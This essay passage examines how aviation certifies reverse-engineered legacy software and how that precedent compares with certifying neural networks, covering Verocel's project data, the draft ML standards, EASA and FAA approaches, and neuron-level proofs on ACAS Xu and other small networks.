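When code and requirements disagree in a conventional project, the programmer can assume that the requirements are right and change the code. A reverse engineering team starts with code that may itself be wrong. Romanski and colleagues conclude that the team can ensure only that the recovered requirements faithfully represent the code. By comparing the two, the team cannot establish that the code contains every function the system needs, that anyone wants the functions it has, or that those functions are correct.

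In one of their examples, an interface allowed the colours red and green, and programmers wrote code to respond to both. Somebody later added amber to the list of allowed colours without changing the code. Requirements written from the code alone will cover only red and green but look complete. An engineer who also reads the interface description will notice that amber is missing. But if the aircraft needs an amber caution and the interface description omits it too, only someone who knows the aircraft will notice.

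The same code can also fit several intentions. Suppose a function hands out blocks of memory without first setting them to zero. The programmer may have forgotten to clear them, or may have relied on another part of the program to do so. An engineer who sees only this function could write a requirement for either design, and each would match the code.

Even when system requirements exist, linking recovered requirements to them takes judgement. Romanski and colleagues imagine a system requirement that the aircraft must inhibit reverse thrust when there is no weight on its wheels. A recovered requirement sets a signal called REVERSE THRUST to TRUE when a certain bit in memory is zero. Linking the two is correct only if TRUE means "inhibited" and zero means "no weight". A reviewer also has to ask how quickly the bit changes when weight comes on or off the wheels, and whether it flickers if the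 aircraft bounces on landing. An engineer who knows that the software works may assume the answers and draw the link.

An accurate description can even make a hazard look intended. In another example, a computer sends one pulse to release a door latch and another to open the door. Engineers install a faster computer and a more responsive latch, which now closes again before the door can move. A programmer fixes this by adding a delay that holds the latch open longer. Nobody tells the system's experts, and the longer current heats the wire until it becomes a fire hazard. An engineer recovering requirements from this code would find the delay, describe it correctly and perhaps even explain it correctly. To discover the danger, somebody has to pass that requirement to people who know about the wire, as the framework requires for every derived requirement.

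### The ban on paraphrasing code

The easiest way to recover a requirement is to translate the code into English. The landing gear line `if (count >= 3) warning = ON;` would become "When the count is 3 or more, set the warning to ON". Romanski and colleagues want projects to forbid this, because an engineer can do it without understanding anything.

Writing a requirement by paraphrasing the code also spoils the tests. Suppose the programmer typed 2 where the design needed 3. The paraphrase will contain the 2, the tester will set the count to 2 and expect a warning, and the test will pass. A better requirement would call for the warning after enough consecutive readings to rule out a single false one. A tester using it would have to think about the sensor, and a reviewer would have something to disagree with.

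The framework therefore calls for some evidence of understanding, which may be a different form of description or additional information such as context or rationale. The team does not always have to recover design rationale. The framework also gives no measure of how much a requirement must differ from the code. Romanski and colleagues warn against overly general requirements too, because a reviewer cannot check them against detailed code, and derived requirements can be lost between the two levels.

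They reduce the review of each recovered document to three questions, which apply to each pair of neighbouring levels. The examples below use code and requirements.

| Question | What the reviewer looks for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is everything in the code necessary? | Functions that the requirements do not call for | A programmer left in code that records internal values for debugging. |
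| Is the code sufficient? | Functions that the requirements call for but the code lacks | The code responds to red and green but not to amber. |
| Is the translation correct? | Errors carried from one level to the other | A list has places 0 to 9, the code reads places 1 to 10, and the requirement repeats the mistake. |

The debugging example exposes a weakness in the first question. If an engineer writes a requirement for the leftover code, the code has a parent requirement and, as Romanski and colleagues acknowledge, no longer looks like dead code. The question about sufficiency has the same limitation, because requirements drawn wholly from the code will never specify more than the code contains. Both questions therefore work only if some of the requirements' content came from a source other than the code.

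### What thirteen projects recorded

Romanski and colleagues used Verocel's database of problems its engineers had reported to analyse thirteen completed projects from an eleven-year period. Together, the projects had about 250,000 effective lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments, an average of roughly 19,000 per project. About 61% of the code was Level A and nearly all the rest was Level B. The customers had debugged and informally tested the software before Verocel received it.

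The engineers still filed 2,064 reports of serious problems, meaning those that had to be fixed and those that had to be either fixed or explicitly justified. The second group would include a square root function that gives wrong answers for negative numbers in a program that never passes it any.

| How the engineers found the problem | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, typically while writing requirements | 1,108 | 54% |
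| Functional and beta tests | 364 | 18% |
| Formal review | 315 | 15% |
| Noticing it while working on something else | 168 | 8% |
| Checking which code the tests had failed to exercise | 87 | 4% |
| System tests | 22 | 1% |

Of these reports, 1,464 concerned errors in the code and 252 concerned errors in the requirements that came with it. Another 99 concerned the intended behaviour, and Verocel always referred these to subject matter experts.

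The 54% figure is good evidence that writing requirements for finished code is useful in itself. To state what a function does in every case, an engineer has to consider cases that the programmer ignored, and the customers' informal tests had missed all of these problems. The figure is weaker evidence that analysis finds more errors than formal testing does. Engineers wrote the requirements before the tests, so the tests could find only the errors that analysis had missed. Verocel also did little system testing, as the study points out.

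Romanski and colleagues compare these projects with conventional development, using statistics that the software researcher Capers Jones published in 1997. Jones gives 77 defects per thousand lines for American military software. Romanski and colleagues assume that 13% of these are serious, the share in Jones's figures for a typical C program, which gives about 10 per thousand lines. Verocel's figure is 8. For defects that users report in the first year after delivery, the same method gives about one serious defect per thousand lines, while Verocel's customers reported only a few minor ones, which Verocel had already documented.

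This comparison is weak because Jones counts every mistake from the first draft of the requirements onward, whereas Verocel began with software that already ran. For code errors alone, Jones's figure is 17.6 per thousand lines, and 13% of that is about 2.3. Verocel found 1,464 serious code errors in 250,000 lines, or almost 6 per thousand, after its customers had finished debugging. Either the code was worse than average or Verocel used the word "serious" more loosely, and the latter is plausible because half of all its reports fell into the top two grades. The absence of reported failures after delivery is more encouraging, but the study doesn't report how many hours the software had flown.

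The body of the study also misstates the average size of these projects as 357,000 lines, which is larger than their total size. The figures in the more detailed appendix are consistent.

### What developers and certifiers reported

The same researchers sent an anonymous survey to professional groups and mailing lists in July 2010. The lists held almost 4,000 addresses, many of which probably belonged to the same people, and 162 people answered the questions about software. They had an average of 16 years of software development experience. About 30% were certifiers, meaning regulators or the engineers whom the FAA authorises to approve work on its behalf. About 40% of all respondents had worked on a project that used reverse engineering.

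In the survey, 18% of certifiers said they reject any project containing reverse engineering. But developers reported that certifiers had initially rejected fewer than 5% of their projects, and only one project in the survey was never approved. Romanski and colleagues assume that developers overcame the early rejections by supplying more documents.

There are other possible reasons for the gap. The certifiers described a policy, while the developers each described a project they chose themselves, and they may have preferred one that went well. Developers who know that a certifier dislikes the practice can also avoid it, or avoid mentioning it. And 18% of the certifiers is only about nine people. Still, the survey shows that approval was common and depended partly on who was judging. In 38% of the projects, developers said that the authorities had asked for interpretations, constraints or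 data beyond those in the standard. About a third of the projects used CAST-18.

Some projects also seem to have been approved without the domain experts whom the study considers critical. Only about 60% of developers said they had access to such experts during reverse engineering, yet the authorities approved almost every project. Some of the other 40% may have worked on simple code that needed no specialist. Even so, the approval rate is not evidence that experts had confirmed what the software was for.

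Romanski and colleagues also asked whether reverse-engineered projects have more problems than others. Of 47 engineers, 27 saw no difference, 13 saw more problems and 7 saw fewer. The word "problems" was ambiguous, as some engineers may have taken it to mean problems with the process and others errors in the software. A process that finds more errors is a good one. They drew no conclusion from a parallel survey on electronic hardware because it received only 19 responses.

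### An Ada library for the Boeing 787

The best-documented case in the study is a runtime library for Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. The library contains routines that a compiler adds to Ada programs to make language features work. It was open-source software maintained by AdaCore. Verocel produced the missing certification documents for Smiths Aerospace, and the FAA accepted a reduced version of the library for the Boeing 787, where it can support applications up to Level A.

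The library was general-purpose, so it had no aircraft requirements. Verocel took the high-level requirements from the published reference manual for Ada and from a description of the part of the language that certified programs may use. Its engineers recovered the architecture and low-level requirements from the code, with help from the same documents. They wrote tests from the requirements, while AdaCore's staff checked that the recovered material matched the intention behind the library.

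The case shows that engineers can reconstruct the middle of a record well enough to satisfy the strictest level of certification. It is weaker evidence that they can recover purpose, since the reference manual already supplied the top of the record and the people who maintained the code were available to answer questions. Even with this help, Verocel wrote in a paper on the library's elementary mathematical functions that it could not deduce by reverse engineering how precise they had to be. Engineers can measure only the precision a function achieves, which does not establish how much its users need.

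Daniels, who worked for Verocel's British company, used this case to validate the framework. Verocel's practice was consistent with it, and Romanski and colleagues inferred that the FAA would probably accept future projects that follow it. But the framework was based partly on their experience with such projects, so a good match was likely from the start. They also had no rejected project for comparison, because all the Verocel projects they considered had won approval. A stronger test would check whether the framework distinguishes rejected projects from approved ones.

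The check found faults with Verocel, which counts in the check's favour. The company's general plans did not describe the role of subject matter experts, and its checklist for reviewing requirements did not cover whether they merely paraphrased the code. Daniels judged the Ada requirements abstract enough anyway, but two of the framework's main safeguards had depended on the good habits of the people involved.

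A little evidence comes from outside the company. *Adapting DO-178C Processes by Implementing a Reverse Engineering Technique* (2014) describes how researchers at TUBITAK BILGEM, a Turkish institute, reverse engineered the DO-178C documents for two industrial libraries. They reported that their technique made certification 2.6 times faster. This supports the claim that others can do the work, but speed doesn't measure whether they recovered the right requirements.

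### When the expert leaves

Daniels also examined a military project with two programmable logic devices, chips whose circuits engineers configure by writing code. Under the original plan, which was conventional, the customer would write the requirements and the design, and Verocel would verify them. But Verocel found the requirements inadequate when they arrived. The customer had built a working prototype first because other teams needed one. Verocel then took over the low-level requirements and recovered them from the code, the customer's higher-level documents and the detailed specifications of the devices that the chips connect.

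Partway through, the customer's expert on the platform left, and the replacement knew the system less well. By then Verocel's engineers had learned enough to suggest changes themselves. They noticed that the design relied on the data arriving before the signal that it was ready. If both arrived together, the chip behaved as though the order was correct. This worked in the laboratory, but temperature and small differences between components can shift signal timing, so the engineers asked for a fixed margin between the two signals. The customer was reluctant to change something that worked, but Verocel refused to support the certification audits until the problem was resolved.

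The engineers judged the code as well as describing it, and found a weakness that had not shown up in the laboratory. This counts against the view that only the original experts can know what a design ought to do. But besides the code, the newcomers had specifications for the surrounding devices, general knowledge of how electronic components vary, and some time with the expert who left. People who understood the overall system also remained available throughout, although Romanski and colleagues note that even they did not fully understand some of the platform's behaviour.

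## Where the aviation precedent stops fitting, and what machine learning standards ask for instead

Reverse engineering works in aviation partly because finished code has fixed versions and readable parts, somebody wrote each line for a reason, and experts can judge the requirements that engineers recover from it. A trained network shares only some of these properties.

### Legacy code and a trained network compared

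| | Legacy code | Trained network | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | A stored copy of the files | A stored copy of the weights, if learning stops before delivery | Yes |
| Readable units | Functions, variables and lines | Weights and neurons that mean little alone | No |
| Author with intentions | Somebody had a purpose, even if nobody can ask them | Nobody chose the weights | No |
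| Expert who knows the right behaviour | Can judge requirements at every level | Can judge outputs and some features | Partly |
| Distance between levels | Often a few lines of code per low-level requirement | Up to millions of weights per requirement | No |
| Finding unintended functions | Trace links and test coverage | Neither works in its usual form | No |

A team can number and store weights like any other file, and know which version a description refers to. But developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for smaller ones on the aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the conversion can introduce subtle discrepancies, so analysts would have to check that their description also holds for the converted network. Updates are also difficult because retraining can change every weight,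 whereas a correction to legacy code may change a few lines and leave most trace links intact.

A trained network has no programmer, which affects how a team handles anything odd in it. An engineer who finds that a program never clears its memory can ask whether the programmer forgot to or had a reason not to. That question has no answer for a puzzling weight, because nobody chose it. Almost every feature that analysts describe would also count as a derived requirement, because nobody asked for it. Safety assessors can examine derived requirements one by one in ordinary projects, but they could not do so for a network with thousands of features.

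An expert on landing who is told that the runway detector relies on bright strips can still object that runways are not bright at dusk. But if a feature responds to a certain texture when the horizon tilts slightly to the left, nobody can judge from flying experience whether that is right.

The distance between levels may be the largest difference. The landing gear network has no level between its sixty weights and the high-level requirement, so analysts have to construct one. Without it, the recovered requirement would read "these sixty weights detect an unsafe landing", and the 2016 FAA-sponsored study warned against requirements that general.

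### Why one test can cover a whole network

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them and look for code that never ran. Suppose the landing gear program contains a leftover line, `if (speed < 90) warning = OFF;`, that no requirement mentions. If all the tests use speeds between 100 and 160 knots, the instruction to switch off the warning never runs. The coverage tool reports this, and somebody asks what the line is for.

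Now suppose that one of the ten middle neurons in the landing gear network has learned the same behaviour. It computes 90 − speed, replaces a negative result with zero, and pushes the output strongly towards "no warning". At 140 knots the result is −50, which becomes 0 and has no effect. At 80 knots the result is 10, and the neuron suppresses the warning. The tests miss this too, but this time no tool reports it. The program that runs the network has no separate line for this neuron, because it repeats the same few lines for all ten to multiply, add, and replace negative results with zero. A single test that produces a positive result in one neuron and a negative result in another exercises every line and both branches.

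Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Coverage still works for the code that runs the network, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights, which a coverage tool treats as data.

Testers could record which neurons have been active instead of which lines of code have run. That would expose the idle neuron in this example, but it would not help if the neurons used a smooth activation function that never quite reaches zero. It would also miss unwanted behaviour that arises only when two neurons are active together, if the tests had activated each of them separately. To restore the original purpose of coverage, testers would need to count the mechanisms they had exercised, and someone would have to identify those mechanisms first.

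### The joint standard is still a draft

The joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee that set out these problems in 2021 has since been writing a standard to deal with them, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The seventh draft, as the two organisations described it in August 2025, covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It also covers nothing above Level C, the second lowest of the four software levels. Developers must still analyse the hazards, and they cannot use the standard for any function the analysis puts at Level A or B.

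The draft's basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need, assessed as a single entity. Developers write requirements for the constituent, manage the data, train the model and verify it. They then follow the conventional standards for the software and hardware that run it. In the landing gear example, the links from the warning requirement would end at the network as a whole. The committee described safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so an assessor would mainly ask how often the network is wrong and whether that error rate is acceptable.

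Nobody can apply the final standard yet. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, after which the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying use cases, originally planned for the second quarter of 2026, now have a target of June 2027.

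### EASA and the learning process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed its own guidance in parallel. Its central idea is "learning assurance": planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and also performs well on new and slightly disturbed inputs. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the guidance, a team with a runway detector would have to do roughly the following:

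1. Define the conditions in which the detector will operate, and show that the images cover them and carry correct labels.
2. Document the whole process, so that an auditor can trace each version of the model back through its training runs to the raw images.
3. Choose measures of performance and apply them to images that the team did not use for training.
4. Put a number on how well the detector will generalise, meaning how far its performance on known images will hold for new ones.
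5. Show that small disturbances, such as noise in the camera, do not upset the result.
6. Show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer has not degraded it.

The second step is a form of traceability that links the model back to its origins. An auditor can use these links to find out which images produced version 12, but not which part of version 12 recognises painted markings.

EASA also asks for explainability, and evidence about mechanisms could be used here. It distinguishes "operational" explainability, for pilots and controllers, from "development" explainability, for engineers and certifiers who need to trace and justify the model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues list some ways to provide explanations: choosing a more interpretable type of model, drawing heatmaps of the pixels that influenced an output, or extracting rules from a network. A developer who cannot achieve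 full insight into the model's internal logic can still proceed, but EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The EASA concept paper of March 2024, which sets out this guidance, has 38 pages on learning assurance and eight on explainability for development and for use after operations.

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In its summary, EASA describes them as a response to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars safety-related systems from learning in service. The proposal would require developers to keep traceable data, use independent data sets for training and testing,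 and monitor performance after delivery.

The proposal is not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was also still pending, although Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had said it was due in 2026. EASA did release a new draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, in 2026. Its June announcement (EASA, 2026) said that the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. The draft also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent.

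In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) says that developers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by refining requirements step by step, as they do for conventional systems. It adds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it", which is close to Saphra's view that an explanation of a network needs its history. But in the paper EASA asks for transparency about a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, all of which an applicant could supply without looking inside the model.

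### The FAA and the Collins cruise-level adviser

The American regulator prefers to start with real applications and write general rules later. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ARP6983/ED-324 emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the model that will actually fly. It expects developers to write requirements about six characteristics of the trained model and to show that the deployed system meets them:

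- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data;
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended operating conditions;
- how large its errors will be in use;
- how much statistical confidence its outputs deserve;
- how far an output moves when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data covers the range of valid inputs.

Like this approach, mechanistic interpretability examines the finished artefact, but developers can measure all six characteristics from data, inputs and outputs. The FAA also defines unintended behaviour more narrowly, as whatever the model does outside its intended operating conditions. In conventional software, a function that no requirement calls for is unintended wherever it operates. Under the FAA's definition, a runway detector that responds to brightness on a sunny day is behaving as intended, because a sunny day is within its operating conditions.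 Its reliance on the wrong cue would matter only if it caused an error.

The FAA has tried its approach on a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose it as a trial because a mistake would have little effect. The network is Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

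Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and its test results for accuracy and reliability. The two sides agreed how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper", its instrument for settling new certification questions case by case. The agreement, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards, is good evidence that a regulator will accept a neural network without an account of what its neurons do. It is weak evidence about harder cases, partly because Collins already had a conventional algorithm for the same task. Developers can presumably use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input, but no such algorithm exists for recognising a runway in a photograph.

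All three approaches therefore link requirements to data, the training process or measured performance, and none requires a link to a part of the network. EASA's development explainability leaves room for evidence of such a link, and the FAA's 2024 roadmap calls for AI decisions that are traceable to requirements and that humans can understand or oversee. But a pilot can oversee advice without understanding the network that produced it. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no objective or test that a developer could omit in return for a well-supported account of the model's mechanisms.

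### Is the substitute good enough?

Collins probably lost little by using a network that nobody can trace internally in the cruise-level adviser. DO-178C requires trace links from code to low-level requirements, and coverage of the code by tests, only at Level C and above. A conventional program at Level D, the adviser's level, would have needed neither. The safety argument that Holloway and Graydon recovered for Level D therefore does not cover the steps between high-level requirements and executable code.

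At Level C the loss is real, but testing can make up for more of it than at higher levels. For large aircraft, regulators want failures with "major" effects, the category behind Level C, to occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. For catastrophic failures the figure is about once in a billion. If a system operates for *n* hours without failing, and those hours are representative of real use, then with 95% confidence

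failure rate < 3 / *n* per hour

The major category would therefore require about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of flight, which simulators could feasibly run. The catastrophic category would require three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

Process records also show what care the developers took with the data and the training, which a reconstruction cannot.

The requirement that data be "representative" is the weak point. If nearly all the runway photographs show pale concrete in sunshine, the training and test images will share this bias. The detector will score well on both, and a statistical estimate of how well it generalises will look good too, because developers normally calculate it by assuming that future inputs resemble the tested ones. Both EASA and the FAA ask developers to check that the data is complete, but photographs can vary in countless ways, and developers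 have to guess which of these affect the network's output. If they found a circuit showing that the score depends on brightness, they would know to collect images at dusk. Evidence about mechanisms would therefore help even an assessor who cares only about performance judge whether the performance tests were the right ones.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than this. It argues in Halldale's article that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, and that AI must meet the same standards as any other system. Pilots have an interest in keeping AI out of decisions they now make. Their argument for equal standards has less force at Level D, but it is still fair at Levels A to C, where assessors of ordinary software expect to trace a requirement down to the code.

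The standards drafters have not treated the substitute as equivalent either. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the joint committee could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B, and that EASA will not initially accept machine learning at those levels. They attribute EASA's caution to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques, and expect the limits to change as techniques improve. An account of a network's mechanisms would not necessarily be enough to lift those limits. Some engineers have nevertheless tried to supply the missing links by connecting requirements to individual neurons in networks small enough to inspect.

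## Engineering trials: linking requirements to parts of small safety-related networks

Engineers began looking for a replacement for the missing trace before the joint committee on AI in aviation existed. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) went through the documents of a DO-178C project and asked what a neural network has in place of each one. The high-level requirements stay the same, and the arrangement of layers and the weights replace the source code.

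Low-level requirements are harder to replace. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers use a network because nobody has managed to break the task into steps, and that anyone who could write low-level requirements for it could also write the code. Low-level requirements must be detailed enough to code from, so the nearest equivalent is the training data, the arrangement of layers and the training settings, which together are everything the training software needs to produce the weights. But nobody can review a million images the way a reviewer can read "three consecutive readings" in a requirement and object to it.

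### Tracing decisions instead of neurons

Aravantinos and Diehl propose two main kinds of link. The first connects a high-level requirement to individual training images. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in a city, every image shows a city, so a direct link would not explain why any particular image was included. They therefore add a list of situations, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and link each image to one of them. The second kind connects each version of the network to the previous version and to that version's score on a chosen measure. Developers arrive at a network by trial and error, so the record should show that every change was an improvement.

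They considered linking weights to the images that influenced them most, but rejected the idea. Nobody could interpret a single neuron, so a reviewer would learn nothing from the link.

Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by presenting the last attempt as the first. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected their paper in 2019, and they printed the reviews in an appendix. One reviewer objected that the list of situations gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirement. That is a fair objection to any method that traces a requirement only as far as the training data.

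### Rules from neuron patterns

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, examine groups of neurons inside the network. They call a neuron "on" if its value is above zero and "off" if it is zero. A pattern lists some neurons and the state each must have, and the others can be in either state. They look for rules of the form "if this pattern, then this output".

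Their example is a network with two inputs, x and y, and four neurons, a to d, which replace negative values with zero:

a = x − y, b = x + y

c = 0.5a − 0.2b, d = 0.1b − 0.5a

score 1 = c − d, score 2 = d − c

When a is on and b is off, c is 0.5a, which is positive, and d is zero. Score 1 is higher, so the network chooses class 1. This is true of every input where x is greater than y and x + y is zero or less, including untested ones.

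The pattern "c on, d off" also guarantees class 1. It covers every input the network puts in class 1 but explains very little, because score 1 is c minus d. Gopinath and colleagues warn that patterns too close to the output are uninteresting for this reason.

To find candidate rules in a larger network, they run many inputs through it and record which neurons in one layer are on. A standard algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is neuron 12 on?" that sorts the inputs by output. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule.

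A program called a solver then searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that produces the pattern but not the output the rule predicts. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear calculation that the solver can check exactly. The search is difficult because there are many possible combinations of states, and the pattern reduces that number by fixing some of the states. If no counterexample exists, the rule holds for every input. If the solver finds one, Gopinath and colleagues add more neurons to the pattern and try again.

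### One requirement traced to a proof

ACAS Xu advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. The FAA was exploring a version made up of 45 neural networks, and Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of them, which has six layers of 50 neurons. The network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The researchers had 384,221 inputs with known answers.

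| Level | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 36,000 to 60,760 feet away, at least 40 degrees off the nose on one side, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, with both aircraft within stated speed ranges. | 195 of the recorded inputs fit this description and receive this advice. |
| From requirement to pattern | Every input that fits the description puts 48 neurons in layer 5 into a particular combination of on and off. | The solver proved this in 2 minutes. |
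| From pattern to output | Every input that produces this combination receives the advice "clear of conflict". | The solver proved this in 5 minutes. |

Together, the two proofs show that the network meets the requirement for every input in the region. The solver also proved this directly, without any pattern, but that took 31 minutes.

They tried two more requirements. The same layer-5 pattern covered only some of the relevant inputs for each, 5,276 of 7,618 for the first and 256 of 441 for the second. They split the proofs into many smaller ones and ran these in parallel. The direct method had timed out after 12 hours on the first requirement. With the proof split up, the covered part took about an hour, and no job on the rest took longer than 2 hours 10 minutes.

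This traces a requirement to the inside of a network, with a proof at each step. However, the trace leads to 48 of the 50 neurons in a layer, which is much less specific than a line of a program. All three requirements specify when the system should not give a warning. Needless warnings are a safety problem too, but none of the three proofs shows that the network warns a drone about an impending collision.

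### How much of the network's behaviour the rules cover

The original layer-5 pattern for "clear of conflict" covers 109,417 recorded inputs, or 28% of the total. But the solver could prove a rule only after Gopinath and colleagues strengthened the pattern, and they do not report how many inputs the stronger version covers.

Advice to turn is much more fragmented. In layer 5, the decision tree produced 5,250 candidate patterns for the four kinds of turn. Together they cover about 55,000 inputs, an average of roughly ten each, and the largest pattern for "weak left" covers only 120. An expert could not review thousands of these patterns one by one.

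These shares also depend on which inputs were recorded. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) instead estimates the probability that an input satisfies each of six ACAS Xu activation patterns. With a realistic distribution of flight situations, such estimates would be closer to what an assessor wants to know.

Some of the recovered rules did make sense to experts. Gopinath and colleagues found that when the other aircraft is 48,608 feet directly behind and heading almost the opposite way, the advice is "clear of conflict" whatever the two speeds are. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and new. It is valid because the aircraft are flying apart, so their speeds don't matter. This expert review resembles the aviation practice of having a subject matter expert judge recovered requirements, and it works because the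 inputs are quantities that a pilot understands.

### The 2025 version of the tool

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the method into a more general tool. Its rules can use thresholds, such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6", as well as whether a neuron is on or off.

They demonstrate it on a network that reads handwritten digits. One rule covers 78% of the fives in a separate set of images without a mistake, and the solver proved it in 15 seconds. But the rule concerns a layer with ten neurons, apparently one for each digit's final score. If so, the rule shows little more than that the network answers "five" when the score for five is high and the others are low. A rule about an earlier layer, for the digit two, is more informative but covers only 18% of the twos. After 20 minutes on this rule, the solver had ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and run out of time on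 the other three.

When a proof fails, the tool narrows the rule and tries again. If the proof keeps failing, the tool eventually narrows the rule to a single known input, for which the proof always succeeds. An assessor who is told that the tool proved a rule should therefore ask how far the tool narrowed it first.

The paper also applies the tool to CLIP, a much larger OpenAI model that matches images with text. The task was to predict from 263,168 internal values whether CLIP would correctly tell a car from a truck. The resulting rules don't seem to show the potential that Gopinath and colleagues see in them. The paper's percentages imply 149 test images, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly (67%). The rule for correct answers selected 103 images, and CLIP classified 69 of them correctly (also 67%), so choosing images at random would have worked equally well.

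### Networks that use cameras

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet network helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway by using a camera image to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the line. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues applied the same technique to TaxiNet.

A network that estimates a number creates a new problem for proofs. A natural requirement is that the estimate be within some distance of the true value, but the solver has no true value for an image that nobody has taken. The 2025 paper shows this with a network that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing section. The tool can prove only that the predictions for a group of inputs stay close to the range of predictions already seen for that group, which establishes consistency but not accuracy.

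The rules can still be useful during operation. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a 2021 NASA presentation by Brat, describes work with Boeing on a monitor that compares TaxiNet's neurons with patterns from past correct and incorrect behaviour and attaches a confidence level to each output. Brat also proposes using such rules to meet an objective in EASA's draft guidance that developers verify the trained model against its requirements and document how many of them the verification covers. The presentation also suggests using the patterns to measure test coverage, which could partly replace the coverage measures that fail for networks. These were proposals by the organisation that developed the tool.

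### Requirements in human concepts

Nobody can specify a truck as a range of values for each pixel, so Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, wrote requirements in words. For example, if the network classifies an image as a truck, the image should contain wheels more strongly than ears. They tested this approach on ResNet18, an 18-layer network that sorts photographs into ten classes with 97% accuracy. The network has no safety function, but it is more like a runway detector than ACAS Xu is.

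The method uses CLIP as a dictionary:

1. CLIP turns captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" into lists of numbers, whose average represents the concept.
2. A linear formula converts ResNet18's internal description of an image, which consists of 512 numbers, into CLIP's format.
3. The strength of a concept is the similarity between the two lists.
4. A solver looks for a description that ResNet18 would label "truck" but in which ears are stronger than wheels.

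Mangal and colleagues drew up 522 such comparisons from the labels on the photographs. They then searched every combination of internal values between the lowest and highest produced by all the photographs that ResNet18 labels "truck". Some comparisons came closer to holding than others, but the researchers concluded that the properties hold only in small regions. In three of the small regions they tried for trucks and cars, the network met every requirement, but each contained only one possible description. Many of the failures may not matter, because the larger regions include combinations of values that no real photograph would produce.

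The meaning of "wheels" in these proofs also comes from CLIP. The conversion formula accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's descriptions, so some of their content is lost. Even a successful proof wouldn't show that ResNet18 recognises trucks by their wheels, because every description in a region might contain more wheels than ears while the network's answer depends on something else, such as the road.

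In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (2020), Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan split trained networks that classify small images, such as handwritten digits, into one module per class. Other networks could reuse these modules without retraining, with little or no loss of accuracy. A requirement can then be traced to a specific module, but linking "recognise sevens" to the module for sevens only repeats the class label. It does not show how the module recognises a seven or when it will fail.

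### Is a proof enough without an explanation?

The ACAS Xu proof shows that the network gives the required advice, but not why. A person could justify the advice with geometry, because two aircraft flying in opposite directions, 36,000 feet apart and 40 degrees off the nose, will pass more than four miles from each other. Nothing in the list of 48 neuron states refers to a passing distance. If analysts found that the network computes something like this distance, they could also predict its advice in situations the proof doesn't cover.

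For that one requirement, the explanation would add little assurance. The proof covers every input in the region, which no set of tests can do, and an assessor has no reason to prefer the seven-minute version to the direct one. The requirement itself still has to be right, and Gopinath and colleagues had to correct the definitions of all three in a later version of their paper.

Tracing the implementation back to the requirements exposes functions that nobody asked for, and the proofs don't replace this check. But one requirement already involves nearly every neuron in a layer, so no neuron is left over for a reviewer to question. Unwanted behaviour could remain anywhere outside the regions the proofs cover.

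For a network with only five inputs, engineers could in principle close this gap by writing and proving requirements for every region of the input space, without explaining how the network works. They cannot do that for a network that takes camera images, because nobody can write down which images show a runway. An assessor of a runway detector therefore needs some account of what the network responds to, and a proof would have to build on that account. Researchers have tried to construct proofs from circuit explanations, so far in very small networks.

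## Mathematical analysis: small networks taken apart completely

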